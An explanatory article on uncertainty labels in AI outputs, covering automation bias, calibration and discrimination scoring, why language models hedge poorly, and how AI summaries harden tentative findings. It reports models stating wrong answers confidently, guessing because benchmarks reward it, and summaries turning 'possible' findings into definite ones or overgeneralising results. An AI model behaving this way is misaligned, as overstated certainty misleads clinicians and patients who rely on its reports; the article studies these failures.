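# Uncertainty labels in AI outputs and over-trust in confident automated summaries

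## Uncertainty labels, reliance and automation bias

An uncertainty label is any word, number or visual mark that shows how sure an AI system's output is, or whether anyone has confirmed it. Examples include a percentage beside a diagnosis and a hedge, which is a word such as "possibly" within the sentence itself. A claim with no label, such as "She has an infection", is an unmarked statement. Computer scientists study whether the uncertainty a system reports matches how often it is wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, look at what people do with the output. Both matter whenever someone reads an automated summary instead of the records behind it.

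Take an invented case from a care home. A sensor under a resident's mattress normally logs about two wakings a night. Over three nights it logs seven, six and eight. On the third morning a carer types into the daily notes: "more confused? maybe an infection". Software then condenses the sensor log and the notes into one line for the nurse coming on shift. It might produce this:

> Possible pattern detected: more waking over three nights; cause not confirmed.

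Or this:

> The resident now has an infection.

The first line gives a nurse a reason to investigate. She might take the resident's temperature, ask about pain, ask the carer what "more confused" looked like, and check whether a medicine changed that week or the sensor slipped. The second line presents an infection as an established finding, although the only support for it in the records is a carer's "maybe". A nurse who reads it might ring the doctor to report an infection, ask for antibiotics, and pass the same sentence on to the night shift, who will have even less reason to doubt it.

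The cautious line also has faults, so more hedging is not automatically better. It omits the carer's remark about confusion, which may be the most useful thing in the notes. It applies "possible" to the extra waking, which a sensor counted, when the doubt is about what the waking means. And if the resident does have an infection, a nurse with twenty other people to see may read the cautious line and put the visit off until the afternoon.

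### What a label can convey

The cautious labels "possible" and "not confirmed" give the nurse different information. A label can convey how likely a claim is, as in "probably an infection" or "70% likely". It can also convey whether the claim is an observation, an inference or a confirmed fact. The eight wakings logged by the sensor are an observation, an infection as their explanation is an inference, and a doctor's diagnosis backed by a laboratory result would count as a confirmed fact. A label can also give the claim's source, in this case a mattress sensor, a carer's note or the software's own guess, and record whether anyone has checked the claim, as "not yet reviewed by a nurse" does.

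These four often do not go together. A claim can be very likely and still unchecked. "Maybe an infection" comes from a good source, a carer who saw the resident that morning, but it is still a guess. A doctor can check a claim and get it wrong. A nurse who reads "70% likely" does not know whether the figure comes from a test or from a language model's reading of three nights of sleep data, and she would act differently in each case.

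Labels about source deserve particular suspicion, because an answer can easily sound sourced and leave the reader with nothing to look up. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each. They distinguish wording about certainty, wording that invokes an authority ("according to the agency's official notice"), and material that the user can open and inspect. In the 368,644 exchanges where the user engaged with a checkable claim, 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is too high, since only about two thirds of the matches held up in a small audit, and the second may be too low, since the saved records may have lost some links. With the first figure corrected for the audit, the ratio is still around sixteen to one.

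### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether a nurse accepts, checks or rejects the output. On Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A nurse may trust the software but have no time to open it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because nobody else is on shift to ask.

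A survey in which staff say they trust their summaries reveals little about safety. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system in the right cases. Someone can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

What does show it is a comparison of the person's decision with the truth. Suppose the summary reads "The resident now has an infection":

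| | The resident has an infection | A new medicine is keeping her awake |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse accepts the summary | Correct acceptance: treatment starts early | Overreliance: the resident gets antibiotics she does not need and stays on the medicine |
| The nurse rejects the summary | Underreliance: a real infection waits another day | Correct rejection: the nurse looks further and finds the medicine |

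Researchers use several names for these cells. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) call the good outcomes correct adherence and corrective overriding, and the bad ones detrimental adherence and detrimental overriding. Checking has no cell of its own because it comes before the decision. A nurse who takes a temperature first will still accept or reject the summary afterwards, but the check takes time whether or not the summary was right.

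*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as both using helpful output and declining unhelpful output, although past research has often measured the two separately. Both have to count, because a nurse who rejected every summary would never over-rely on one but would get no benefit from the software. When a summary makes several claims, the nurse can also accept only some of them, such as believing the waking count but doubting the infection.

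A stricter way to score reliance, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues, starts from what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the outcomes. Someone who starts with the right answer and gets wrong advice either keeps their answer (correct self-reliance) or follows the advice (overreliance). Someone who starts with the wrong answer and gets right advice either follows the advice (correct AI reliance) or keeps their answer (incorrect self-reliance). Cases where the person and the system agreed from the start are not counted. That seems fair, since a nurse who already suspected an infection and then reads "infection" has not shown that she relied on the advice.

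This approach requires researchers to record a participant's first opinion. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided once on their own and again after the advice, and 20 of the 22 recruited novices. A nurse at handover often reads the summary before she has seen the resident, so she has no first opinion to revise. These experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how an uncertainty label affects her. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) proposes that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one item of evidence, and verify any disagreement. He presents this as an ideal at one end of a scale and does not claim to have observed clinicians who work that way.

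### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The idea comes from 1990s aviation research, when cockpit computers were taking over route calculation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported signs of it in pilots' accounts of their own flying, in flight simulators and in student volunteers.

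This tendency leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, often when contrary evidence is available. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert. Lee and See describe what looks like a large-scale omission error, in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies the same terms to clinicians. In the care home, giving a resident antibiotics because of the unmarked line would be a commission error if the resident had no infection. It would be an omission error if nobody checked on another resident who had stopped drinking because her sensor had logged nothing unusual.

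One early experiment, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, measured both. Each of 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to hold a target steady while watching gauges and a map. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events during the session. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

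The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed it in an average of 3.92 of the six.

On average, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. By that measure they trusted it too little, yet they usually followed it even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Their reliance on the aid clearly did not match their trust in it. These were students earning course credit, doing a demanding task with no lives at risk, so the exact rates will not carry over to a hospital ward. The group with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it, so removing the aid would have eliminated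 the automation errors but increased the total number of errors.

Automation bias and overreliance overlap but are different. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output in a particular case, and automation bias is one explanation for it. A nurse who examines a resident carefully, finds a slight fever and wrongly agrees with the AI summary that the resident has an infection has over-relied on the summary, but not because she failed to look for herself.

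Uncertainty labels can help with errors of commission but not omission, because a label can only qualify a statement that the software has made. "Cause not confirmed" may stop a nurse from treating an infection that does not exist, but it does not help a resident whom the software never mentioned. Helping that resident would take a different kind of notice, such as a statement that the sensor cannot detect how much anyone has drunk.

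### Calibration and discrimination

A label that expresses likelihood can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination, and a system can do well on one and fail on the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Suppose the software writes "60% likely" beside every infection it suspects, and six in ten of those residents turn out to have one. The label is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help staff decide whose room to visit first, because every resident has the same number. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point about language models in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, also using a constant 60%. They extend it to wording, since a model that hedges everything equally gives no signal about any particular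 answer. If every line in the handover begins with "possible", the word doesn't help staff tell which findings are more likely to be right.

Confidence figures can also rank cases correctly but misstate how likely each one is. Software might write "95%" for residents who mostly have infections and "85%" for residents who mostly do not. A nurse could use those figures to put the residents in a sensible order, but the 85% would badly mislead her about the second group.

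Readers' confidence can also be tested for calibration and discrimination. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and developers can often use these to measure the model's confidence, but ordinary users see only the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate from the wording alone how likely an answer was to be right, and compared those estimates with the model's internal confidence. They call the difference in calibration the calibration gap, and the difference in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when the models explained their answers in their default style.

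### Two questions about wording

An uncertainty label could change how much people rely on AI outputs without helping them check or reject more of what is wrong while still accepting what is right. If "possible" made nurses slower to act on every summary, true or false, it would only replace overreliance with underreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction mathematically, between the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss that arises when people cannot tell when to follow it.

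In everyday chatbot use, uncertainty wording is only weakly linked to users asking for evidence or confirmation. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer contained such wording, the ratio of users who asked for either to users who simply carried on was about 10% higher, after adjusting for topic, answer length and model. The records don't show what people looked up outside the conversation. They also can't show whether the wording caused the difference, which experiments are better able to test.

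Mishra and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on both questions, though it varied a display and not a hedge. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments behind it. When the two visibly agreed, people followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. When they visibly disagreed, behaviour did not change. The display therefore changed how much people relied on the advice without helping them spot errors. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right, so the result shows that people can be persuaded by an uninformative cue. It does not show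 how they would respond to a cue that tracked the errors.

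## How a language model's doubt reaches its wording

Nothing in the way a language model produces text guarantees that its hedges turn up more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one, often the most probable. Suppose the summary in the care home so far reads "The resident has an", and the model gives "infection" a probability of 0.55. If the software picks the most probable token, the next word is "infection", as it would be at a probability of 0.99, and the nurse would see no difference.

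A language model produces a hedge such as "possibly" as it does any other token, when it assigns that token a high probability at that point in the sentence. The hedge is therefore not a direct measure of the model's uncertainty. Training can make hedges more probable where the model tends to be wrong, but it can also make them probable in every medical sentence, or in none.

A language model's wording can hide how uncertain it is about a fact, such as a person's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. If a person's birthday never appeared in its training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over all 365 days. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, since each date would be right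 about one time in 365. But if the model then gave a date, it would look as certain to a reader as the date it gives for Einstein's birthday.

### Three ways to estimate model confidence

Developers who can see the token probabilities can multiply them together to get the probability of a whole answer:

$$P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

If the model gives "urinary" a probability of 0.50, then "tract" 0.98 and "infection" 0.99, the probability of that exact phrase is their product, about 0.49. This can understate the model's confidence in the finding, because "UTI" and "bladder infection" have their own probabilities. The product is easiest to interpret on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Many customers also lack access to these probabilities. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) queried five models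 through a cloud service, and every reply came back with the probability fields empty.

Another method is to show the model a claim and ask whether it is true. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, did this with short factual notes that a model had written from its own knowledge. They presented each note alone, asked for one word, Yes or No, and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

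If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Anyone can get a cruder score without access to these probabilities by asking a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Pham Van and Tran ran their model six times and recorded how many runs produced each note. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief behind any of them. This check would catch DeepSeek-V3's three conflicting birthdays, but it can miss a mistake that the model repeats. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned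 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, and two runs could easily have agreed on 2.

Even so, checking just two answers for agreement removes a lot of errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked four models 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, each model answered once. In the other, the model answered twice and judged whether its answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. The wrong-answer columns below are calculated by subtraction from the paper's published scores, so they may be off by a point. Abstentions make up the rest of each total.

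| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones, so the models' internal doubt carried information about their errors. But the check also removed some right answers, and it takes three calls to the model instead of one.

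### Scoring the estimates

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right, and average the differences, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states one of two confidence levels each time:

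| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The 90% group was right 80% of the time and the 60% group 40% of the time, so

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8-0.9| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.4-0.6| = 0.15$$

On average the stated confidence is off by 15 percentage points.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, written AUC or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If $c_i$ is the confidence of right answer $i$ and $c_j$ that of wrong answer $j$, with $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones:

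$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \Bigr)$$

In the example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

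If the developers now relabel "90%" as "80%" and "60%" as "40%", the ECE falls to zero and the AUC stays at 0.71. Relabelling can therefore repair calibration, but it can't add discrimination the model lacks. The constant "60% likely" label described earlier would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Researchers can calculate the AUC directly from hedges because it depends only on their order, but to calculate the ECE they must first decide what percentage a word like "possibly" stands for.

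### How well models rate their own answers

Asking for a percentage is the easiest method for an ordinary user, and it works unevenly. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared chatbots with people on several tasks. In predictions of American football games, ChatGPT-3.5 expected to get 67.1% right and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. In a later trivia game with 22 two-option questions, where pure guessing would score 11, each chatbot played 100 times:

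| | Average right | Own estimate afterwards | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| People | 11.5 | 9.7 | 0.50 |

Haiku's estimate of its total score was nearly right, but its confidence in individual answers was no better than chance at identifying the wrong ones. Gemini overestimated its score the most, yet its confidence was second best at separating right answers from wrong ones. In another game, with questions about a university whose data was not online, the AUCs for ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 ranged from 0.52 to 0.58.

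Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's news article on the work, describes the results more starkly than the paper does. It highlights a drawing game in which Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. It also reports that only the people could adjust their expectations after a task. That does not fit the results of the trivia game above, in which both Claude models' estimates improved after playing and the people's did not. The chatbots date from 2023 to early 2025, so none of these figures is a good guide to how newer models would do.

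### How often models hedge unprompted

Most readers never ask a model for a percentage, so they see only the hedges it produces by default. Sadi and colleagues counted those hedges in the answers of five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the subject removed. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

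The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge did signal a higher chance of error. But the AUROC for using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones was only 0.56, because hedges were rare. In roughly seven out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, either both had a hedge or neither did. On the study's figures, a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have checked about one answer in six and found about a quarter of the mistakes.

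The incomplete questions are a harder test because a model has to guess whom the question is about in order to answer. The models asked for the missing detail or declined in 33.7% of cases and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the subject the model had assumed or noted that something was missing.

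The 75.3% figure is probably somewhat too high. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but classed "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" errors carried a mild warning. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on this coding. After rereading the definitions and scoring again, they agreed perfectly, so they had settled on the same rule, though it may not have been the right one. The study included no proprietary models.

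Pham Van and Tran's figures come from October 2026 and a different situation, because their prompt told the models to hedge. Each answer had to state what the supplied facts supported and then what the model itself knew, with wording to match its confidence. The table gives the accuracy of the second part, on questions whose supplied facts were sometimes missing or false:

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: answers | Right | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: answers | Right |
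|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

When the models used the confidence words, answers with more confident wording were right more often. But Qwen left the words out of 67% of its answers and Llama out of 29%, despite the instruction to use them. Those unmarked answers were right less often than the ones marked "I am confident", by 21 percentage points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. A nurse would be wrong to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence with either model.

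### Why the wording departs from the confidence

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. On most of these benchmarks, a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects to score $p$ points by guessing, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. In their 2025 paper, they examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

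Some evidence supports the argument, in addition to the arithmetic. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of 4,326 questions and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often on the same questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The agreement check described earlier also cut errors and lowered accuracy in all four models, so a company choosing by accuracy would leave it out.

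That is good support for the claim that accuracy tests reward guessing, but weaker support for the claim that they cause confident wording. A test that scores only the answer gives "probably 30 September" the same mark as "30 September", so it penalises abstaining but not hedging. In the 2026 paper the researchers, most of them at OpenAI, acknowledge that their division into right, wrong and abstain is deliberately simple, and that tests should also handle phrases such as "I would guess". Their experiments also use finished models, rather than training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing its wording.

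Human raters may also contribute to overconfident wording. After a model has learned to predict text, companies commonly have people compare its answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more probable. If raters prefer answers that sound assured, the model will learn assured wording regardless of its confidence. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, are consistent with this explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and afterwards they matched less well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already described later training as reducing false statements but also making models somewhat less calibrated.

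The GPT-4 plots are reasonable evidence that something in this stage of training harms calibration. They don't show that the raters' preferences were the cause, because reinforcement learning changes many things at once. They also cover only the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, and those could become less calibrated without the model hedging any less in its prose.

A simpler explanation is that models copy the style of what they were trained on. Encyclopedias and textbooks mostly state facts flatly, and people who don't know someone's birthday rarely publish a sentence about it. This is plausible, but none of these studies varied the training text and then measured hedging. Kalai and colleagues do give a reason to doubt that adding more "I don't know" to the text would cure the errors. Their proof allows for training text that is free of errors and full of abstentions,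 and it still finds that

$$\text{error rate} \gtrsim \text{share of training facts that appear exactly once}$$

for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, a model fitted closely to that text should be wrong on at least 20% of them. This result is about errors before any later training, though, and not about tone. The two Gemma models hint that tone can shift from one generation to the next, since Gemma 3 27B left 80.9% of its wrong answers unhedged and Gemma 4 31B 60.8%. That change could have come from the text, the later training or the difference in size.

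### Making the words match the confidence

If tests encourage guessing, one remedy is to put the cost of a mistake in the question. Kalai and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. Answering is worthwhile only when

$$p - (1-p)\,L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

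With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The researchers gave the models an equivalent rule, phrased as partial credit for abstaining, and the models abstained more as the stakes rose. So a prompt can change how cautious a model is, but this one did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

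Abstaining also withholds an answer the reader may need. A nurse would rather see "possible infection" than nothing. Pham Van and Tran tried to keep the answer and adjust its wording. They trained a small network on notes labelled true or false to estimate the probability $p$ that each new note was true. Its inputs included the yes-or-no check and the agreement across six runs. The network reached an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the yes-or-no check alone, so combining several signs of doubt worked much better than asking the model outright.

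A formula then turned $p$ into the confidence $c$ that the wording should express:

$$c = \frac{pU}{pU + (1-p)\lambda}$$

Here $U$ is the reward for a true note and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a false one. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1, and $U$ to 2 for a note that helped answer the question and 0.25 for one that did not. A helpful note with a 50% chance of being true is therefore worded as if it had a 67% chance, and an unhelpful note with the same chance is worded as if it had a 20% chance. This may suit a system that has to pick an answer, but a person who read the hedges as probabilities would misjudge how likely each note was to be true.

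The graded wording improved the system's answers. When the researchers worded every note as "I am confident", the score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) fell by 7.1 points with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 9.3 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But another call to the same model read the hedged notes, and the researchers did not test whether people would use them equally well.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested automatic hedges on people. The system added a hedge to each turn on which an AI worker's belief entropy was high, meaning that probability was spread widely over the possibilities. Of the 42 hedges, 29 fell on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones, so about a third were false alarms even though they were based on the model's internal uncertainty rather than its habits of style.

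A mapping from confidence to words may also work less well for a different model. When Pham Van and Tran applied the network trained on Qwen's notes to Llama's, its calibration error was 0.10 to 0.11, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 after retraining on Llama's notes. A company that replaces the model behind its care-home summaries would need to recalibrate the labels, even if nurses still see the same words, such as "possible" and "likely".

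## How summaries change the certainty of what they report

Token probabilities and repeated sampling can measure a model's confidence in its own answer. They help much less with a summary, because a summary needs to convey the doubt of whoever wrote the record. In the care home, a model can have high confidence that the carer typed "maybe an infection" and still write "infection". Checking how often six summaries agree might not catch this, because all six could leave out the "maybe".

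A faithful summary keeps the certainty of its source, even if the source is wrong. If a carer's note says that a resident may have an infection, "carer suspects an infection" is a faithful summary whether or not the resident turns out to have one. But a summary has to leave out most of the record, and hedges are easy to cut. Shortening "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" keeps the name of the disease but removes the uncertainty.

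### Ways a summary can change certainty

These examples are invented:

| Change | In the record | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge dropped | "Possible pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" |
| Tentative finding hardened by stronger wording | "Symptoms suggest a urinary infection" | "Diagnosed with a urinary infection" |
| Plan recorded as done | "Book a chest X-ray" | "Chest X-ray performed" |
| Finding generalised beyond its sample | "Fewer falls among 60 women over 80 who took the drug" | "The drug prevents falls in older people" |
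| Source or date lost | "Daughter thinks she had a stroke around 2019" | "Previous stroke" |
| Doubtful item carried on without its context | "Monday: possible clot. Tuesday: scan clear" | "Possible clot" |

Dropping a hedge is the simplest form of hardening. The summary in the last row keeps its hedge, so a check that looked only for missing hedges would pass it. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), which breaks the evaluation of summaries into separate questions, adds a variant of the lost source, in which a summary restates one study's claim as a broad consensus.

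### Whether hedges survive

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested how summaries change the certainty of medical findings, using 1,200 documents taken from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They marked 9,184 findings and the words showing how certain the writer was, then sorted the findings into five levels. These ran from "no evidence of" through "likely", "possible" and "unclear" to conditions a doctor only meant to check for, such as "rule out pneumonia". They then asked gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a handover summary for clinicians and a plain-language version for patients.

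With an ordinary prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five findings into definite statements. Telling the models to preserve hedges did not fully prevent these changes.

The two-in-five figure is more worrying, because turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" can mislead readers. A model could miss the original level of uncertainty without misleading anybody, because the scale is so fine that "concerning for" and "concern for" are three levels apart. Both figures come from unusually difficult material, because the researchers favoured documents with many kinds of uncertainty. They also labelled the findings with search rules, which two reviewers judged 82% accurate on a sample of 891, so some apparent changes may be labelling mistakes.

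Condensing can't be the only cause, because models also change certainty when the task doesn't require shortening. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one case, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the enlarged space to the disease.

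Across the five models, between 24% and 38% of the paraphrased radiology sentences differed in certainty from the original. For scientific findings the range was 38% to 64%, rising to 44% to 75% when the researchers asked for the style of a *New York Times* report. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

These rates depend on a judge model, gpt-5.4-mini, which compared each pair of sentences without being told which was the original. The researchers checked it against 129 people, who agreed only weakly with each other about which sentence sounded more certain. The judge matched the group's average view better than a typical member did, so it was a reasonable substitute, but given the weak agreement, many of the shifts it counted must be slight. The direction of the shifts is more reliable, because random errors by the judge would produce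 as many falls in certainty as rises. Judge error could explain the imbalance only if the judge systematically rated machine-written prose as more certain.

Informal hedges may be the most easily lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) studied shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos on YouTube. The shortened versions lost mainly conversational hedges, and any increase in formal ones was too small to make up for the loss. A carer's "maybe" is also a conversational hedge, but findings from Japanese videos may not apply to English care notes.

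### Findings stretched beyond the evidence

A summary can also overstate a finding by widening the group it applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from scientific and medical journals. They looked for three kinds of broad claim. The first is a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective". The second is a result stated in the present tense, because "the drug reduces pain" is a broader claim than "the drug reduced pain" in one trial. The third is a recommendation to act.

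One paper, for example, concluded that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks, and it added a claim of safety that was not in the paper's conclusion.

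Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already contained at least one broad claim. The table shows the share of summaries that did, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
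| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model the researchers tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They have no firm explanation. Telling a model to "be accurate" may therefore not make it keep the limits of a finding.

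Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Their table makes that advice look weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced broad claims for 40 abstracts and ChatGPT-4.5 for 41, but Claude's result fell just short of statistical significance while ChatGPT's just reached it. The share of abstracts for which Claude produced broad claims also rose with each model, from 19% to 31% to 40%.

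The researchers also compared summaries of the full articles with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The difference in breadth between the expert summaries and the articles was not statistically significant. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', but the ratio between the percentages of summaries with a broad claim is smaller. For example, if 20% of the expert summaries had contained one, the odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21 for the models' summaries, which means 55% of them would contain a broad claim, a little under three times the experts' share.

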